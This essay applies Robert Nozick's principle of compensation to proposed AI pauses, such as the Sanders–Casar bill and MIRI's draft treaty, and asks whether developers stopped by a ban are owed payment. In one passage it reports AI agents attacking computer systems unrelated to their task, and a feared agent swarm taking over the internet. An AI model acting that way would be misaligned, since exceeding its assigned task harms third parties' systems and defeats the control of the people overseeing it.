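# Nozick's principle of compensation and what an AI pause would owe

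## Rights, risk and what an AI pause would forbid

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, one limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Part of his defence is a principle of compensation. Roughly, people who forbid an action merely because it might cause harm must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. His example is a driver with epilepsy whom others want off the road, though the driver may never hit anyone.

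The principle may also apply to AI. Scientists, campaigners and some American legislators want a moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The moratorium would be a legally enforced ban on training more capable models, for a time or until some condition is met. The case for it rests mainly on harm that such models might do but have not yet done. If Nozick was right, such a ban could be fully justified and its supporters could still owe compensation to the people it stops.

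### Rights as boundaries

Nozick pictured a person's rights as a line that encloses an area around them in moral space. Someone crosses this boundary when they act upon the person or their property in a way that the person's rights rule out without consent. A surgeon and a knife attacker may make the same cut, but only the attacker commits a boundary crossing, because the surgeon's patient agreed to it. The picture comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, though Nozick let people consent to more than Locke did. Locke held that nobody can license their own killing, because nobody has a right to suicide. Nozick thought that people may permit others to do anything to them, unless they have an obligation to some third party not to permit it.

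This leaves open whether crossing the line is forbidden or is allowed as long as the person who crosses pays the victim full compensation. Full compensation is the smallest payment that leaves the victim no worse off than without the crossing. Nozick distinguished forbidding an act from pricing it by the penalty. In his sense, a system forbids an act if it punishes the person who does it, for example with a prison term, on top of making them compensate the victim. If it only charges them for the damage, it puts a price on the act.

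Risk complicates this account, because a risky act may end up crossing no boundary. Nozick could not find a principled way, within the natural-rights tradition, to say how small a chance of a rights-violating harm already violates the right. The obvious proposal is that an act with probability *p* of doing someone a harm of size *H* violates their rights when *p* × *H* reaches some fixed value *v*, so that a graver harm needs a smaller probability. The natural candidate for *v* is the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain to happen, and in that tradition stealing even a penny or a pin is a violation. If *v* is a penny and a death counts, purely for illustration, as a loss of ten million dollars, then an act violates someone's rights once it carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them, which calls many ordinary activities into question. If *v* is higher, a defender of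 the view has to explain why taking a penny for certain violates rights when a gamble with a larger expected loss does not.

With no line to go by, Nozick considered what people might do about any particular risky act. He saw three options:

1. Forbid the act and punish it, even if nobody comes to harm or the person pays for the harm.
2. Allow the act, provided the person compensates those whose boundaries they actually cross.
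3. Allow the act, provided the person compensates everyone they put at risk, harmed or not.

Paying everyone at risk makes sense if the exposure itself crosses a boundary, for instance because people know of it and are afraid. The recipients could also pool the money to compensate those who are harmed, which would have the same result as paying only actual victims. Paying only actual victims can leave harm uncompensated, because victims may die and the damage may be more than the person who caused it can pay for. Nozick also discussed the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, each accepting the risk from other drivers, for example, in exchange for the freedom to drive. This bargain looks fair where everybody both imposes the risk and bears it, but much less fair where a handful of companies impose a risk on everyone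 else.

Nozick needed a rule for bans to explain how a state could arise without wronging anyone. He started from a state of nature, where there is no government and people enforce their own rights. Most of them hire a protective agency to do it, and one agency comes to dominate the territory, but a few independents still pursue thieves and attackers themselves. Suppose an independent decides that one of the agency's clients robbed him, and sets out to punish the client. He may have the wrong person, or may punish too harshly. The agency could wait and act against him only if he got it wrong, but by then the client may be badly injured or dead. So the agency wants to stop, in advance, anyone whose methods it considers unreliable, including some independents who have the right culprit and would violate nobody's rights. An anarchist will object that this ban is the injustice on which every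 state is founded. Nozick answered that the agency may impose the ban if it compensates the independents for the disadvantage, and that the cheapest way to do so is usually to protect them as well. An agency that controls the use of force in a territory and protects everyone in it is a minimal state. Nozick opposed redistribution, so he relied on the duty to compensate to justify making paying clients cover the protection of people who never signed up.

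### What a moratorium would forbid

American law's current approach to AI resembles a scheme that compensates actual victims, but it is less generous to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, on the existing liability rules, under which companies are liable for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Under that standard, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its model causes harm. A moratorium would prohibit the largest models outright instead of leaving them to liability rules.

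The best-known call for an AI pause is one sentence long. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and tens of thousands of people signed it. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI far better than every human at practically every mental task. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The signatories named no enforcer, penalty or date, and their conditions might never be met, so nobody could work out from the statement how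 much compensation would be owed.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. AI counts as advanced if its training took 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). Casar stressed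 that the bill would not pause all AI, and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

This pause has no end date, and its length would depend on how fast the government hires officials and writes rules. Nozick holds that the prohibitors, the people who impose a ban to gain security, owe the compensation. In this case, the government acting for them would control how long the loss lasted.

It is unclear exactly which systems the permanent ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later bill text, as Stan describes it, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains, along with any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change affects who would lose what, because a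 model that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is much closer than one that surpasses them at most tasks, and on a loose reading may already be on sale.

This is clearly prohibition in Nozick's sense. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face what they call the corporate death penalty. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, so an owner could lose an existing system as well as the freedom to build one. The bill faces long odds in the present Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), though several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it. In March 2026, Sanders had introduced a U.S. Senate bill to stop construction of new data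 centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. That ban would restrict builders and landowners directly, and AI developers only indirectly.

An international ban could reach further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) contains a draft agreement under which states would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. States would also outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. According to the *Summary* of the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, the agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit post-training (the further training of a finished base model) above 10²³ and all training above 10²⁴. The last limit is a tenth of the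 size at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. The agreement would cover computing clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would exempt most home computers but probably not a well-equipped university laboratory. The research ban would also apply to people who own no chips. An earlier version of the paper (2025) put the length of the halt at "potentially decades". A halt that long could end researchers' careers, and compensating them for that would be different from compensating a company for the months it takes to staff a ministry.

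### The dispute over pausing

People who want a pause argue that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely, but much of the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. Some of the best support for it comes from Amodei (2026), who opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes today's models can, and that an extra year or two of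 work on alignment, meaning work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Sanders told reporters, in remarks that Roll Call carried, that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them go on.

Opponents argue that a pause would delay medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, some people will die because of a delay. Opponents also worry about rivals. President Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race, and some in the industry reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" on both grounds, and adds that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts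 this last point more than he argues for it. This matters because if developers cannot build advanced AI safely, the cures may never arrive either. The worry about rivals is as much a reason for a treaty as against a ban. Still, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken the treaty.

### When a developer pauses itself

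In his second essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

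This is a voluntary pause, a delay that a developer chooses for itself, and the principle of compensation does not apply to it. The delay is still a sacrifice, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But nobody imposed it on Anthropic, which could have started training on schedule without risking a fine or a prison sentence. Anthropic is like a driver with epilepsy who decides, without being asked, to sell the car. Other people may be safer as a result, but they did not forbid the driver to drive, so they owe no compensation.

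Voluntary restraint has a different standing once a law requires it. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Under such a law, Anthropic would lose only the days beyond the 14 it already gives up, while a competitor with no wait of its own would lose all of them. It is doubtful that Anthropic could claim compensation for a rule its own chief executive had asked for, since Nozick holds that consent makes it permissible to cross a person's boundary.

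Promises to pause fall somewhere in between. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and presents the ban as a way to make the companies keep them. Casar objected that no other industry gets to set safety limits by its own tolerance for risk. But a published policy is ordinarily not a contract, and a company can revise it. If the state enforces the policy after the company has changed its mind, the restraint is no longer voluntary, and the question of compensation arises again. It would also arise under the industry-wide pacing that Amodei proposes, in which developers in democratic countries agree on limits with government support. Developers that signed would have consented, but one that refused, and that the government compelled to follow the same limits, could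 claim compensation.

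## What the principle says

Nozick reached the principle by proposing a rule, finding cases where it failed and revising it. He began with people who have neither the money nor the insurance to compensate anyone they might harm. If the law forbids them to do something risky, it may punish someone who has hurt nobody. Many ordinary acts also carry some risk to others, so a society that banned all of them for people who couldn't cover the possible harm would not be very free. But if these people are allowed to act, others may be harmed and receive no compensation.

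Keeping the driver with epilepsy off the road for life may prevent no accidents. Other people can't tell in advance which risky drivers will turn out to be harmless, and Nozick asked why a harmless one should bear the full burden of their ignorance. That burden is heavy in a society that depends on cars. The driver can hire a chauffeur or take taxis, but those cost money.

### Who should get nothing

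Nozick thought it too broad to say that the people who gain safety from such a ban should compensate everyone it restricts, though that is a natural response. Suppose someone wants to play Russian roulette on you, and you stop them in self-defence. You surely don't have to compensate them for the lost game. Or suppose a manufacturer wants to use a process that is very efficient, and harmless if all goes well, but very risky for the people who live nearby. If the residents prevent it, the manufacturer loses money, but Nozick thought they obviously didn't have to make up the loss.

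In both cases the forbidden act might have harmed no one, like the epileptic's driving. A player who loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger will leave the stranger unhurt five times out of six. So the chance that an act would have harmed no one can't be enough to require compensation for forbidding it.

Nozick's first repair was to limit compensation to common activities. These are types of action that people generally do, that play an important part in their lives, and that a person can't lose without serious disadvantage. If others forbid such an action to one person because it might cause harm and is "especially dangerous when he does it", those who impose the ban for their own security must compensate him for the disadvantage. The rule gives the answers Nozick wanted. The driver with epilepsy has a claim because almost everybody drives, while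 the roulette player and the manufacturer have none because hardly anybody plays roulette on strangers or runs a dangerous factory process.

The rule is hard to apply because the same action can be described as several different types. The roulette player is also having fun, and the manufacturer is also earning a living. Under those descriptions, both are doing something ordinary in an unusually dangerous way, and so is the driver. But someone who didn't want to pay the driver could say that the forbidden activity is driving with a seizure disorder, which few people do. Nozick saw that a single description isn't enough to show whether an act is common or unusual. People would need an agreed way of sorting actions into types before they could apply the rule, and he had none to offer.

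### Writing software or playing roulette

The same problem comes up with AI. Under the common-activity rule, developers could claim compensation for a moratorium only if they were doing something that almost everyone does. A developer might describe training a model as writing software or running a business. But Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). Nozick used Russian roulette as an example of an activity that can be banned without compensation.

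Training a model large enough to fall under the Sanders–Casar pause appears to be rare and special. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the pause would begin. It could not rule out that another 22 had reached that size. The 33 came from about a dozen developers, while the group's full database held more than 3,700 models. There will be more by now, but training at this scale is still not a common activity like driving a car. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes, so European lawmakers already treat these models as a separate class.

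The equipment is also unusual. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Its computers drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, and about half of the capacity went to research and training. A company with a million H100s could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, and GPT-4 itself was over the 10²⁵ threshold, so a developer could argue that large runs are becoming routine. But they are routine only for a handful of companies, and the rule covers things that almost everyone does.

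Counting how many people do something doesn't fully answer the developer, though, because few people drive with epilepsy and Nozick still classed what they do as driving. A better reason for treating frontier training like the factory is that its danger comes from the process, not from who carries it out. Most of the extra danger goes away if a healthy driver takes over from one with epilepsy, but a dangerous training run stays dangerous if an equally competent company takes it over.

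A licensing system would blur this contrast. Suppose the department that the Sanders–Casar bill would create gave charters to careful developers and denied one to a developer it considered careless. That developer would resemble the driver, because it couldn't do something that others were free to do. Its work still wouldn't be something that almost everyone does. Under the common-activity rule, developers are probably owed nothing, but only if people accept that "writing software" is too loose a description of their work.

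### The final version

Nozick thought that, if the problem of description could be solved, the rule might need to cover some unusual activities too. He imagined a manufacturer who could earn a living only by using the dangerous process, and a person who could enjoy nothing in life except playing Russian roulette on someone else with a gun of 100,000 chambers. He granted that both suppositions were extravagant, but thought that perhaps these people should be compensated, because a ban would put them below the normal situation. An ordinary manufacturer who loses only the most profitable of several options is worse off, but not disadvantaged in this sense.

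This led Nozick to the principle of compensation, under which people "disadvantaged by being forbidden to do actions that only might harm others" have a claim to compensation for the disadvantages the ban imposes on them for other people's security. A few pages earlier, he had rejected a broader claim that also called for compensating people for disadvantages, but here "disadvantage" no longer includes every loss. Prohibitors now have to ask what the ban leaves a person with, and mostly no longer need to argue about what type of act they have forbidden.

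Here is whether the prohibitors would have to pay under each version:

| Case | Pay everyone restricted | Pay only for common activities | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with epilepsy who depends on a car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roulette player with other pleasures | Yes | No | No |
| Roulette player with 100,000 chambers and no other enjoyment | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Manufacturer with other profitable methods | Yes | No | No |
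| Manufacturer with no other way to earn a living | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Whether banning a factory process requires compensation can therefore depend on who owns the factory. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) imagined poor people using charitable donations to open a factory that uses the dangerous process. Their neighbours could stop a rich competitor from using it and pay nothing. To stop the poor owners, they would have to pay enough to lift them out of disadvantage. Since that would be extremely expensive, the neighbours would probably have to live with the danger until the owners had prospered enough to lose their claim to compensation. Rabinowitz objected that the amount of risk people may impose on others shouldn't depend on their wealth. Strictly, the neighbours may ban the process in either case, and the owners' wealth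 affects only how much they must pay, but this doesn't help neighbours who can't afford the compensation.

The roulette result is harder to accept. With 100,000 chambers, each pull of the trigger has a 0.001% chance of killing the victim, which makes the player's claim a little more plausible. But the principle's wording does not depend on the number of chambers. Someone whose only pleasure in life is playing with an ordinary revolver is also doing something that only might harm others, and would also lose all enjoyment if stopped. It is hard to believe the intended victim would owe this person anything. So the principle seems to need an upper limit on risk, above which people may stop an act without compensating the person they stop.

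The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads such a limit into Nozick's account of the independents who enforce their own rights. The dominant agency may suppress, without compensation, those who intend to violate rights or whose recklessness creates a substantial risk that they will. It has no grounds for complaint against those whose methods are about as reliable as its own. Compensation applies only to the independents in between, whose methods are moderately risky.

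A limit like this could determine whether AI developers are owed compensation for a pause. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. This is ten thousand times the risk from one shot of the 100,000-chamber gun, and not far below the one in six of an ordinary revolver. If Nanda is right, supporters of a moratorium could argue that developers are far above any reasonable limit and are owed nothing for being stopped. But Nanda's figure is for AI in general. A single training run presumably carries a small part of that risk, and Nozick tended to judge risky acts one at a time.

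### Checking a case

Nozick didn't set the principle out as a list, but his discussion yields six conditions:

1. Someone forbids an act and will punish anyone who does it, even if it harms nobody.
2. The act might cross other people's boundaries, but might not.
3. The risk is serious enough to justify a ban.
4. The prohibitors impose the ban to make themselves, or the people they act for, more secure.
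5. The person has some reason for doing the act other than getting paid not to do it.
6. The ban puts the person below the normal situation.

If all six hold, the prohibitors must compensate the person for the disadvantage, but they need not make up any further loss. If a ban deprives someone of some luxuries and their livelihood, for example, they may have a claim only for the livelihood.

Nozick narrows the second condition considerably by using "harm" to mean only boundary crossings. A model harms people in this sense if it kills them or breaks into their computers, but not if it takes a company's customers by offering a better service, however much the company loses. A ban meant only to protect existing businesses from competition would therefore fall outside the principle and need some other justification.

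For the third condition, Rabinowitz found two tests in Nozick's book. Under the first, based on fear, a risk is serious enough if allowing the act would frighten the people it threatens and leave them uncompensated for their fear. Rabinowitz thought both the epileptic's driving and the factory process passed this test. The second, based on knowledge, applies when someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition held. They may not act until they have checked, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. Nozick had in mind people who punish a suspect without good evidence of guilt, but the test also suits AI rather well. A developer that knows its next model would kill people unless it was properly aligned may not release the model before finding out whether it is. If nobody can reliably find out, the developer has to wait.

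The fear test is awkward when several people contribute to the same danger, because it applies to each person's act separately. Rabinowitz described an owner whose factories together frighten the neighbours, who may insist that the owner reduce the danger or close the factories. If the owner instead sells each factory to a different buyer, the danger is the same, but no single factory is risky enough to ban. Similarly, a dozen AI companies could together create a risk that nobody would accept from one company. Nozick's remedy was for people to agree to limit the total risk, but such an agreement binds only those who join it. A developer that stayed out could say that its own training runs were not dangerous enough to forbid.

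The fourth condition is hard to apply when motives are mixed. Rabinowitz describes a community that bans private enforcement of rights partly for safety and partly to attract industry. The people it restricts seem to have a claim to something extra, since the community gains more than security from restricting them. Nozick didn't say what that would be. The same question would arise if a government paused AI for safety but also hoped to give its own companies time to catch up with foreign ones.

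The fifth condition is meant to stop people from inventing threats to sell relief from them. Nozick's example is a neighbour who plans an ugly building only so that you will pay to prevent it. This is an unproductive exchange, because paying leaves you no better off than if the neighbour had never had anything to do with you, and the neighbour never wanted the building. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, uses the same idea to distinguish two roulette players. A cynical player, who threatens to fire only to collect money for not firing, gets nothing when others forbid it. Handfield admits that it is hard to find one passage where Nozick says so decisively, but it fits what Nozick wrote. A sincere player wants to play and is worse off for having to stop, but normally gets nothing either, because losing the chance to play does not count as a disadvantage. AI developers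 are sincere, since they want to build models and sell access to them. A company that announced a reckless training run just to claim compensation would not be.

Nozick also didn't say how people would apply the principle. Rabinowitz suggested three steps. The prohibitors explain to the person why they may forbid the act, warn that they will punish it whether or not it does any damage, and offer enough to make up for the disadvantage. Once they have made an adequate offer, they may punish the person for going ahead, even if the person refused it. An AI company therefore couldn't defeat a moratorium by refusing compensation.

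Nozick wrote that he was "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out. He didn't derive it from anything deeper, and he had no theory of disadvantage. He thought it was acceptable to start with something fuzzy as long as a principle of roughly this kind was correct. He jokingly admitted that he would be much harder on a rival principle in the next chapter. Rabinowitz replied that, without an argument for the principle, people can judge it only by its implications and its fit with Nozick's other views.

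Nozick excused the missing details by saying they didn't seem to matter for his argument for a minimal state, and he may have been right. Independents who can no longer enforce their rights, and who get no protection in return, are disadvantaged on almost any definition. But if a company has to stop training larger models and can still sell the ones it has, whether it is disadvantaged depends on the definition.

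## Whether a ban can be rightful and still create a debt

A company that wants payment for a moratorium faces a more basic problem than showing that it is disadvantaged. Several of Nozick's early critics argued that no ban could create the kind of debt he described. If a risky act violates other people's rights, they argued, the people at risk may stop it and owe nothing, just as you owe a burglar nothing for locking your door. If it doesn't, they have no right to stop it, and paying afterwards doesn't make stopping it right.

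### The dilemma

Jeffrey Paul stated the dilemma most directly. If an independent's risky way of enforcing his rights violates the rights of others, an agency that suppresses it is only defending its clients and owes him nothing. If it violates nobody's rights, the agency is in the wrong, and Paul thought it deserved punishment at the very least. Robert Holmes raised a similar dilemma about an agency that has a monopoly on force but protects only its paying customers. Either the agency wrongs the independents by suppressing them and so acts immorally, or it doesn't wrong them and so has no reason to start protecting them, in which case no minimal state arises.

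Robert Paul Wolff considered how the ban looks to the agency. The agency bans only methods it thinks improper, so in its view the independents have suffered no disadvantage. This version of the argument is easier to resist than the others, because the neighbours of a driver with epilepsy may be sure that he shouldn't drive and still see that he has no way to get to work.

In 1977 the libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett complained that Nozick had confused a price with a penalty (quoted in Warren, 2026, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*). Paying the asking price makes an exchange permissible because the seller agrees to it. Compensation is what a wrongdoer owes afterwards, and it restores what it can to the victim without making the act permissible. For Barnett, only the person who holds a right can waive it, by consenting.

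Warren sides with the anarchists but thinks this charge slightly misses its target. Nozick never held that people may violate any right they like as long as they pay. He held that when people cross a boundary to reduce certain risks, and compensate those they disadvantage, they violate no right in the first place. So Warren restates the objection as a disagreement about what can excuse a boundary crossing. On the strictest view, only clear-headed and informed consent can. A milder view adds three exceptions:

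- Consent is impossible, as when a doctor treats an unconscious passenger on a plane.
- A moral catastrophe is imminent.
- The crossing prevents another crossing, as when someone running from an axe murderer cuts across a neighbour's land.

Nozick also needs an exception for bans on acts that are risky but not aggressive. Warren thinks that once rights have exceptions like this, no principle keeps them few. Warren also finds the payment suspicious, because it looks like an admission that something morally questionable has happened.

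Anyone who accepts the dilemma must reject compensation for AI developers. If training a frontier model violates rights, a government may ban it without paying developers. If it doesn't, developers may go on training, which is probably worth far more to them than any payment. A developer who asks for compensation concedes that the government may impose the ban, so the request depends on Nozick being right that a rightful ban can still create a debt.

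### Forbidding on condition of payment

Nozick called the dilemma "too short". He wrote that you may have a right to forbid an act, but only provided you compensate the people you stop from doing it. The payment is part of what makes the ban permissible, rather than redress for a wrong already done.

The law already recognises something similar. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court held that the crew had been right to stay, since leaving would have been reckless, but that the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. Similarly, Warren's runaway does nothing wrong by fleeing an axe murderer across your garden, but most people would expect them to come back later and pay for the flowers.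 A debt therefore doesn't prove that the debtor did wrong, which makes Warren's suspicion about the payment much weaker.

These cases show only that such debts are possible. Neither the dock's owner nor the gardener had endangered anybody, whereas the person Nozick wants to compensate is the source of the danger. The argument for paying him is that he may turn out to be harmless. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the acts in question as ones that carry a significant risk but don't themselves violate rights. They are riskier than, for instance, standing on one foot on your own land across from a neighbour's rose bush. The dilemma leaves no room for such acts, because Nozick's critics assume that nobody may interfere with an act that violates no rights, and Nozick denied this.

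Nozick still had to explain why the prohibitors may act without an agreement, since they know in advance whom they are stopping and could negotiate. He insisted on negotiation for ordinary exchanges, because no theory fixes a fair price and the two sides should settle how to divide the gains. But if you pay a man not to endanger you, you get only what you would have had if he had never come near you, so Nozick thought the man had no claim to a share of your relief. Suppose you would pay up to $50,000 to keep a risky driver off your road, and staying off it costs him $6,000. In a free bargain, his market compensation could come close to $50,000. Full compensation would be $6,000, and under Nozick's principle he gets only the part of that loss that counts as a disadvantage.

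Later in the book, Nozick asked why the prohibitors needn't make up the whole loss. He was attracted to two opposed positions. One is that people may restrain those who are dangerous, and so owe them nothing. The other is that a dangerous person might never have hurt anyone, so nobody has a right to restrain him and anyone who does owes him everything he lost. Nozick compared paying for disadvantages to the resultant of two forces that pull an object in different directions, where both forces help to determine the path the object takes. He denied that it was a way to split the difference between the two positions.

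Splitting the difference and Nozick's principle produce different sums. Suppose a ban costs a driver $10,000 a year, made up of $7,000 for taxis to work and the shops and $3,000 for the lost pleasure of driving. Someone who thought the two positions equally likely to be correct, and split the difference, would pay $5,000. Under Nozick's principle, the driver gets $7,000 if only the taxis count as a disadvantage. A company that loses $10 billion without falling below the normal situation would get $5 billion if the difference were split, and nothing under Nozick's principle.

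The metaphor from physics isn't an argument, though, and it conflicts with Nozick's own account of compensation. If danger is one of the forces, a greater danger should pull the answer closer to paying nothing. But Nozick's payment doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

### The licence to cross and pay

Much of the hostility to the principle properly applies to a broader idea Nozick discussed just before it. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls this idea "cross and compensate". It allows people to cross anyone's boundary without asking, provided they pay what that person would regard as full compensation. For example, it would permit a stranger to sneak up and break your arm if he paid you enough.

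Under cross and compensate, whoever creates a risk pays the people who bear it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would have AI developers do much the same. Under the principle of compensation, people who escape a risk by stopping someone pay the person they stop. Cross and compensate covers every kind of boundary crossing and requires full compensation, while the principle covers only bans on risky acts and requires compensation only for the disadvantage those bans cause. Sobel complains that few of Nozick's readers have distinguished the two, because most focused on whether he had justified the state. The difference matters for AI because cross and compensate would let a company train a dangerous model if it could pay everyone it endangered. The principle of compensation gives no such permission and applies only once somebody has banned the training.

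Sobel thinks cross and compensate fails in any case. Nozick defined owning a thing as having the right to decide what happens to it, and a stranger who may use it for a price takes away part of that right. Nozick also tied people's rights to their ability to plan their own lives, which suffers if others may interrupt their plans by paying them. A further problem is the rich recluse, modelled on Howard Hughes, who is so afraid of contamination that he would refuse any sum to accept even a trace of pollution. If nobody may pollute until he is satisfied, much of the economy has to stop.

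The recluse is not a counterexample to the principle of compensation, because prohibitors have to make an adequate offer but the other side doesn't have to accept it. Sobel's points about ownership and planning are harder to answer. A moratorium overrides what a company wants to do with its own chips and interrupts the plans of the people who work there. On one reading, Nozick moved to the narrower principle because the broader one ignored consent. If so, he reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since a driver can also lose his licence without consenting.

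If owning a car never included the right to drive it in a way that endangers others, as a defender might answer, then the driver with epilepsy had no right to drive, and the case for compensating him disappears. To keep both the ban and the debt, Nozick has to say that the driver has a right that is too weak to rule out the ban but still entitles him to compensation from the people who impose it. This position is coherent, but Nozick has no argument that such rights exist, apart from the fact that the driver's case seems to require one.

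Warren takes Nozick's later career as a sign that the position is unstable. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarianism seriously inadequate. He also wrote that there was no need to decide whether people have a right to discriminate that a law may override, or no such right. Warren thinks this is what happens when exceptions multiply and rights become one more item in a cost-benefit calculation. But Nozick said he changed his mind because he had neglected the symbolic importance of dealing with shared concerns through government. In a 2001 interview, he said he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian. His change of mind is weak evidence against the principle of compensation, since he didn't mention that principle when he explained the change.

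### Two reasons to owe nothing

Even if Nozick's reply works, supporters of a moratorium could give two reasons why they owe developers nothing. They could say that frontier AI is so dangerous that stopping it is self-defence. That argument would cancel every claim to compensation, including that of a young researcher whom the ban leaves without a career. Or they could say that a company barred from training larger models isn't disadvantaged. This would cancel only the claims of those who still have good options, but it would do so even if the danger were fairly modest.

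Nozick's text supports the appeal to self-defence less than it first appears to. On page 79, he describes stopping the roulette player as self-defence. But he also denies compensation to the factory's owner, although nobody in that case is fending off an attack, and neither explanation depends on the size of the risk.

On page 86, Nozick says that people need to be compensated only for bans on activities "whose risk is serious enough to justify prohibition in this manner". If anything, this counts against the self-defence argument, because a risk must be serious before anyone may ban the activity, and those who ban it then owe compensation for the disadvantage the ban causes.

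Page 88 is the most helpful to supporters of a moratorium. Nozick imagines an independent who decides whom to punish by consulting tea leaves. He writes that anyone may stop such a high-risk activity in self-defence, and he doesn't mention payment there. But about twenty pages later, he has the dominant agency supply protection to everyone it prohibits from using unreliable or unfair methods against its clients, which seems to include the reader of tea leaves. His discussion of preventive detention is even more awkward for supporters of a moratorium. He writes that even where a danger is significant enough to permit restraint, the public must compensate the people it restrains. For those "predicted to be highly dangerous", he imagines a pleasant area, fenced and guarded, with resort hotels.

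The Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, in which the seriously reckless get nothing, is therefore more a sensible repair than something found in these pages. Another possible reason the roulette player gets nothing is that he uses a stranger as a prop in his game without asking, which wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. If so, the game is already a boundary crossing and the principle never applied to it. This explanation doesn't show that AI developers are owed nothing, because a company that trains a model on its own computers doesn't use bystanders in that way. The danger to them is a side effect, as it is with the factory. People who compare AI training to Russian roulette therefore have to rely on the size of the risk.

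Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, describes self-defence as a right to use the least force necessary to prevent a violation, and a moratorium that rested on self-defence would have to keep to that limit. MIRI's draft agreement would ban runs far smaller than many that developers have already completed. Its supporters may have good reasons for a low cap, for instance that better methods will let developers do more with less computing. But developers have completed runs of this kind dozens of times without disaster, so stopping them is a precaution and is hard to describe as repelling an attack.

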